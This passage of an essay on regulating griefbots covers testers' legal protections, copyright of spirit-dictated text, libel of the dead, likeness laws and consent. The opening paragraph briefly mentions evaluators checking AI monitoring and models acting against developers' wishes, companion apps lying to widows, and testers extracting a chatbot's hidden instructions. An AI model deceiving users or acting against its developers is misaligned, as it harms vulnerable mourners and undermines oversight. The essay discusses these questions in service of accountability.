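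Such access reveals things that a test account cannot. In a review that October, METR judged that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, partly because METR had seen examples that the company left out of the published version. But these evaluators mostly look for dangers such as a model acting against its developer's wishes. They are not responsible for checking whether a companion app lies to a widow, and the app may belong to a small firm that rents the model. A griefbot company would need its own examiner, or at least a regulator entitled to see its hidden instructions and the complaints it receives.

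### Protection for testers

A reporter who poses as a widow or a thirteen-year-old to test a service usually breaks its terms. In the United States this is unlikely to be a crime in itself. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that researchers who planned to open fake accounts on job sites to look for discrimination would not break the main hacking law by violating the sites' terms. But a company can still close the accounts, as Facebook did in 2021 to New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. In 2024 hundreds of AI researchers signed an open letter asking companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith, though such a promise would cover only the companies that chose to make it.

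Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no public-interest defence. An ordinary conversation through the tester's own account should be legally safe, but getting a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions is less clearly so. Some tests are illegal because a tester who checks whether a model will make sexual images of children may create one. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved organisations run these tests. A similar permission could cover less extreme tests of personas, provided that testers used invented people, kept records and told the company about serious faults.

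Testers are better protected against libel claims than the Daily Mail was. Since the Defamation Act 2013, a company that sues in England must show that the publication caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss, and a reporter can defend the case by showing a reasonable belief that publishing was in the public interest. A reporter with a complete transcript can often prove that the story is true. Defending a case is still expensive, which may discourage a small charity more than it would Reuters.

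### Promises to expel impostors

The Spiritualists offered to police themselves. Monslow told the Commons that the movement had pledged to take all possible measures to remove impostors, and its leaders promised in an open letter to expose them publicly or take them to court. Reginald Paget interrupted him to ask, "What is the Spiritualist movement?" Monslow could name two main organisations, but neither had power over mediums who did not belong to it.

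The promise had some effect. In 1955 the Spiritualist newspaper *Two Worlds* helped to expose Roy, whom the police could have investigated but apparently did not. However, there seem to be no published figures for how many mediums the organisations expelled. They could refuse Roy a church platform, but he could go on working under a new name because he did not need their approval to advertise and hold séances in a private house.

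AI companies have more control over their products than the Spiritualist organisations had over mediums. Meta, for example, could delete a chatbot everywhere at once, but its record in 2025 shows that this control is not enough. Its spokesman blamed the celebrity chatbots partly on a failure to enforce the company's own rules, and its written rules had themselves permitted the harm to children. Meta made changes in both cases after a reporter asked questions. Similarly, Character.AI's restriction on teenagers followed lawsuits, and OpenAI's rules on imitating private individuals followed newspaper coverage of Project December.

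Self-regulation has therefore mostly meant that companies correct problems that outsiders find. A company could do better by publishing the results of a test like the one with Margaret and Frank for each new version of its persona, including the bad results, and letting a regulator repeat the test without warning.

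## Rights of the person who is imitated

An official who invents a person to test a service needs nobody's permission. Griefbots imitate real people who had their own opinions about what should happen to their names and letters, and British law on mediums never required anyone to consider those opinions. The Acts of 1735, 1824 and 1951 protected the public, and the consumer rules protect whoever pays. Jane Yorke, who claimed to speak for Queen Victoria, would have faced the same charge whatever words she attributed to her.

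### Who owned the words of Cleophas

An English judge once had to decide what rights living people had in words attributed to a spirit. The medium was Geraldine Cummins, an Irish novelist and playwright. According to *Favourite Cases* (Mathers, 2020), she covered her eyes with her left hand, took a pencil in her right, went into a trance and wrote more than 2,000 words in an hour and a half. She attributed the words to Cleophas, a follower of Jesus. According to the Taranaki Daily News, the script purported to continue the Acts of the Apostles.

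Frederick Bligh Bond, an architect, attended the sittings. He took the manuscripts away, punctuated them and sometimes added historical notes. When he published some of the material in a Spiritualist newspaper, Cummins sued him. The judge decided the case in July 1926, and it was reported in 1927 as *Cummins v Bond*.

Bond argued that there was no copyright because a spirit had supplied every word. He also said that he had passed some details from his brain to the medium's, and that the spirit had meant the messages for him, since they concerned Glastonbury Abbey. He had sometimes rested his fingers on her hand as she wrote, but this only slowed her down.

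Cummins and Bond both believed that the words came from Cleophas, who was long dead, and Mr Justice Eve did not dispute it. But the messages were in archaic English, which dates from some sixteen or seventeen centuries after Cleophas's time, so Eve reasoned that Cummins must have translated them. This seemed to make her and Cleophas joint authors, but Eve said he had "no jurisdiction extending to the sphere in which he moves" and considered only people who were alive when the work was written. Futility Closet's *Dead Letters* (2011) quotes his conclusion that "authorship rests with this lady". He ordered Bond to pay the costs.

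In Cummins v Bond (1927), Mr Justice Eve did not have to decide whether the spirit Cleophas had dictated the text to the medium Geraldine Cummins. She owned the copyright whether she had translated his words or written the text herself, and Cleophas had no share in it.

Copyright in a griefbot's new sentences would probably also belong to somebody living. Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives copyright in a work that a computer generates without a human author to whoever made the necessary arrangements, which here would mean the company or the customer. Copyright in the dead person's own letters generally lasts for seventy years after the writer's death and passes to the heirs, so a friend who uploads a dead man's letters may need his family's permission. But copyright does not protect a way of talking, and it may not protect a text message as short as "Take a proper coat,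 love".

### Why the dead cannot be libelled

In English law only a living person can sue for libel, and a case normally ends if the claimant dies before judgment. Until 2010 libel could also be a crime, so relatives of a dead person could try to prosecute. In 1887 the family of John Batchelor, a Cardiff politician, prosecuted the writer of an insulting mock epitaph for him. The judge, James Fitzjames Stephen, said that the dead have no rights and can suffer no wrongs, and the prosecution failed.

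American law also generally bars claims for defaming the dead. *A Right to Be Left Dead*, an article in the California Law Review, says this is partly because a dead person cannot take offence. It also points out that the living need to be free to revise their opinions of the dead as new evidence appears. Rhode Island, unusually, allows claims over defamatory obituaries published within three months of the death.

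The better reason for limiting legal protection of a dead person's reputation is the need for free discussion. Without such limits, a biographer would have to satisfy the descendants of everyone she criticised. This reason is less convincing for griefbots, because a biographer writes under her own name and readers can check her evidence, while a griefbot speaks as the dead person, so its mistakes look like that person's own admissions.

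Living people keep their legal rights when a griefbot talks about them. If a bot of Daniel's mother told him that a named neighbour had stolen from her, the neighbour could sue for defamation, provided the accusation had caused serious harm.

### New words from real material

A medium had very little material from the dead person to work with. Mrs Lyon received her husband's supposed messages as raps on a table, which nobody could have mistaken for a recording of him. A griefbot can use a man's real messages, his photograph and a copy of his voice, and can mix new statements with his real ones. Spitale and Germani point out that someone might be happy for their family to read their diary after their death, but not for software to write new statements from it.

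The person who creates an imitation may be a stranger. In October 2024, Drew Crecente discovered that somebody had used the name and photograph of his daughter Jennifer, who was murdered in 2006, to make a character on Character.AI. Users had held at least 69 chats with it. The company deleted the character under its rules on impersonation. In China, fans made an avatar of the singer Qiao Renliang, and his parents said it "exposed scars".

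Families also make these imitations for public use. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, a student killed in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, first made an AI version of him to hear his voice. In 2025 they used it in an interview with the journalist Jim Acosta as part of their campaign for gun control. Oliver's parents knew him far better than any fan knew Qiao, but they were still guessing at what he would have said.

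### American laws on replicas of the dead

Some American states let heirs control the commercial use of a dead person's identity. California's law covers celebrities. According to *AB 1836*, the California Assembly's analysis of a bill to extend that law, the right passes to heirs like other property and lasts for seventy years, but before the bill it did not cover expressive works such as plays, books and films. The bill narrowed that exception. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, since 1 January 2025 it has been illegal to put a digital replica of a dead celebrity's voice or likeness in a film or sound recording without consent, with some exceptions. Wolff's *California Expands Its Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law* gives the basic sum an offender may owe as $10,000. Daniel's mother was a nurse, not a celebrity, so her family could not use this law.

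*A Right to Be Left Dead* criticises two other state laws for applying the same rules to the living and the dead. New York's 2020 law protects people who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument. Louisiana's 2022 law lets people block unauthorised commercial use of an identity for fifty years after death.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects the voice and likeness of everyone, famous or not. Under the text of the Act (Tennessee General Assembly, *HB2091*), the right lasts for ten years after death, then ends once the heirs have gone two years without using it commercially. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) explains that someone who knowingly makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public without permission can be sued and also commits a crime. If the person is dead, permission must come from the executor or heirs.

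The Act also covers tools, which could include a private griefbot. Shearman & Sterling's *Tennessee Snatches Voice from Jaws of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the provision, which applies to software whose primary purpose is to produce "a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice, or likeness". A general voice-cloning program does not fit that description, but a bot that a company builds to speak in one dead man's voice might. The company would be safe if his widow was his heir and had agreed, but it might not be if the customer was a former girlfriend. A text-only bot would probably be outside the Act, because it produces neither a voice nor an image.

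The *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would give everyone, living or dead, a national right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance. After a death, the right would go to the heirs, or to whomever the will named, for ten years. These holders could renew it for five years at a time, up to a limit of seventy years, if they were still making public use of the person's voice or likeness.

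The bill mainly covers public uses. It would punish people who make an unauthorised replica available to the public, and companies that offer a product primarily designed to imitate specific people without permission. A service that lets any customer upload any relative's messages is not designed around specific people, so the bill probably would not cover it unless the service advertised itself as a way to copy someone without consent. The bill would not cover a text-only griefbot.

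*Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), a release from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, announced that the Senate Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved the bill on 18 June. On 30 September, Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it without a formal vote, which any senator can block. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz objected because he feared the bill would restrict satire and other free speech. The bill does not seem to have become law since.

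### Denmark and European data protection

In 2025 the Danish government proposed to give everyone, not only performers, a right against realistic digital imitations of their appearance and voice, lasting until fifty years after death. It planned for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026. As proposed, the law would not affect a private griefbot, because it covers imitations made available to the public.

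Data protection law looks more promising, since it covers private messages and applies even if nothing is published. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation excludes the dead, as Spitale and Germani note, and Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 defines personal data as information about a living individual. EU countries may add their own rules for the dead. France lets people leave instructions for their data, and Denmark extends data protection for ten years after death. The Danish extension could do more about a private griefbot than the new likeness right, because it applies to a company that processes a dead woman's text messages even if nobody else sees the result.

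Elsewhere, the living people mentioned in the messages have a stronger claim than the dead person. A mother's texts to her son will probably discuss his sister's health or an aunt's divorce, and the griefbot company needs a lawful basis for using that information. Replika's owner lacked a lawful basis for processing personal data in Italy.

| Law or bill | Whom it protects after death | For how long | Does it cover a private griefbot? |
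|---|---|---|---|
| California | Celebrities | 70 years | No |
| Tennessee | Everyone | 10 years, then until two years pass without commercial use | Possibly, if it copies a voice or image and no heir agreed |
| NO FAKES bill | Everyone | 10 years, renewable up to 70 | Mostly not |
| Danish likeness proposal | Everyone | 50 years | No |
| EU and British data protection | Nobody, unless a country adds its own rule | Ten years in Denmark | Usually only to protect living people named in the messages |

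### What people say they want

In August 2023, a legal scholar at Seoul National University surveyed 222 American adults about the case of Catherine, a woman in her twenties who had died in a car accident. Her grieving friends were thinking of paying a company to recreate her as a "virtual android" from her texts, recordings and pictures. When nobody knew what Catherine would have wanted, 11 per cent of respondents found this acceptable and 77 per cent did not. When her parents agreed, 27 per cent found it acceptable.

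Half of the respondents, chosen at random, then read that Catherine had agreed to be recreated, and 58 per cent of them found it acceptable. The other half read that she had objected, and only 3 per cent of them found it acceptable. When asked earlier to imagine themselves as Catherine, 59 per cent of respondents said they would not want their friends to recreate them, and 28 per cent said they would.

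The sample was small, and a "virtual android" ordered by friends sounds stranger than a chatbot made by a daughter. Asking people the same question before and after telling them about Catherine's wishes may have led them to think her wishes ought to matter. But the difference between 58 and 3 per cent is too large for these faults to explain.

The scholar uses a simple model to argue that the law should ban such imitations unless the person agreed in advance. Suppose that being imitated gives a person a benefit *b*, which is negative if she dislikes the idea, and that recording her wishes takes effort *e*. If the law allows imitation unless she objects, she will object only when *b* is below −*e*, so people with a *b* between −*e* and zero are imitated against their wishes. If the law requires consent, people with a *b* between zero and *e* miss something they would have liked. Since most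 people seem to dislike the idea, the consent rule should make fewer mistakes.

The model also includes the relatives' benefit, which is its weakest point. The scholar assumes that relatives would gain little from an imitation of someone who didn't want one, because they would respect her wishes. That may be true if she objected, but most people die without saying whether they object, and their relatives might gain a great deal.

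### Consent in advance or a refusal in the will

Researchers who want to protect the dead disagree about what should happen when a person left no instructions. Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska of the University of Cambridge argued in 2024 that the dead person should ideally have agreed while alive, or at least the next of kin should give permission, and that the mourner must also agree to take part. They illustrate the need for the mourner's agreement with an imagined case in which an elderly man secretly buys his children a twenty-year subscription to a bot that imitates him. After his death, one of them gets a stream of unwanted emails in his voice, and neither child can cancel the contract.

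Edina Harbinja, Lilian Edwards and Marisa McVey would instead allow the imitation unless the person had refused it. *Governing Ghostbots* (2023) suggests that people could put a "do not bot me" clause in their wills. Robin Williams did something similar before such bots existed, by restricting the use of his image for 25 years after his death. Most people make no such plans, and someone of Catherine's age probably has no will. A griefbot company also wouldn't normally see the will of a customer's mother. A refusal would work better in a public register that companies had to check. The NO FAKES bill would create a public directory, but it would be for heirs who want to keep control of a likeness, not for people who don't want to be imitated.

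Requiring permission from the next of kin has a different problem, because the next of kin is often the customer. Such a rule would have helped Qiao's parents against his fans, but it would not protect a woman whose son wanted a bot of her, since he could give permission himself.

### The mourner's side

A strict consent rule would forbid nearly all the griefbots that mourners now want, because most of the people they imitate died before anyone could have asked them. In the experiment by Manning and colleagues, ten of the sixteen participants chose a grandparent, and three chose someone who had died at least about twenty years earlier. One participant found closure in the conversation, and it is hard to see how it left the person imitated worse off.

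Those bots also used only the participants' own descriptions of the dead, not anything that had belonged to the dead. People have always imagined what a dead parent would say, and Spitale and Germani cite earlier work finding that nearly 96 per cent of people keep some bond with the dead, for example by talking at a graveside. A law against describing a dead relative to a chatbot would interfere with the living far more than it would help the relative.

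A private bot built from letters is a harder case, because the letters may hold secrets that the writer kept from the rest of the family. Even so, the reasons for limiting private use are much weaker than those for limiting public use. A sensible rule might let close relatives make a private griefbot unless the dead person had refused, and require written consent from that person, or at least from the heirs, before anyone publishes the bot or sells access to it. Under such a rule, Drew Crecente would have had a legal right to the removal of the bot imitating his daughter, which Character.AI took down as a favour.

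### Art and history

Even a rule limited to public uses could do harm if it lasted too long or had no exceptions. The Musée d'Orsay could not have asked van Gogh for permission to imitate him, and a playwright who invents lines for Margaret Thatcher doesn't need permission from her children. Strong rights for heirs would also mostly benefit the estates of famous people, which could use them to suppress unflattering portraits as well as fakes.

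The NO FAKES bill exempts news, satire, scholarship, and documentary or biographical works, even partly fictional ones. But the exemption for documentaries and biographies does not apply if the replica gives a false impression that the person took part. A documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain used a synthetic copy of his voice for lines he had never spoken, without telling the audience. That film would probably have lost the exemption, though an on-screen notice might have preserved it.
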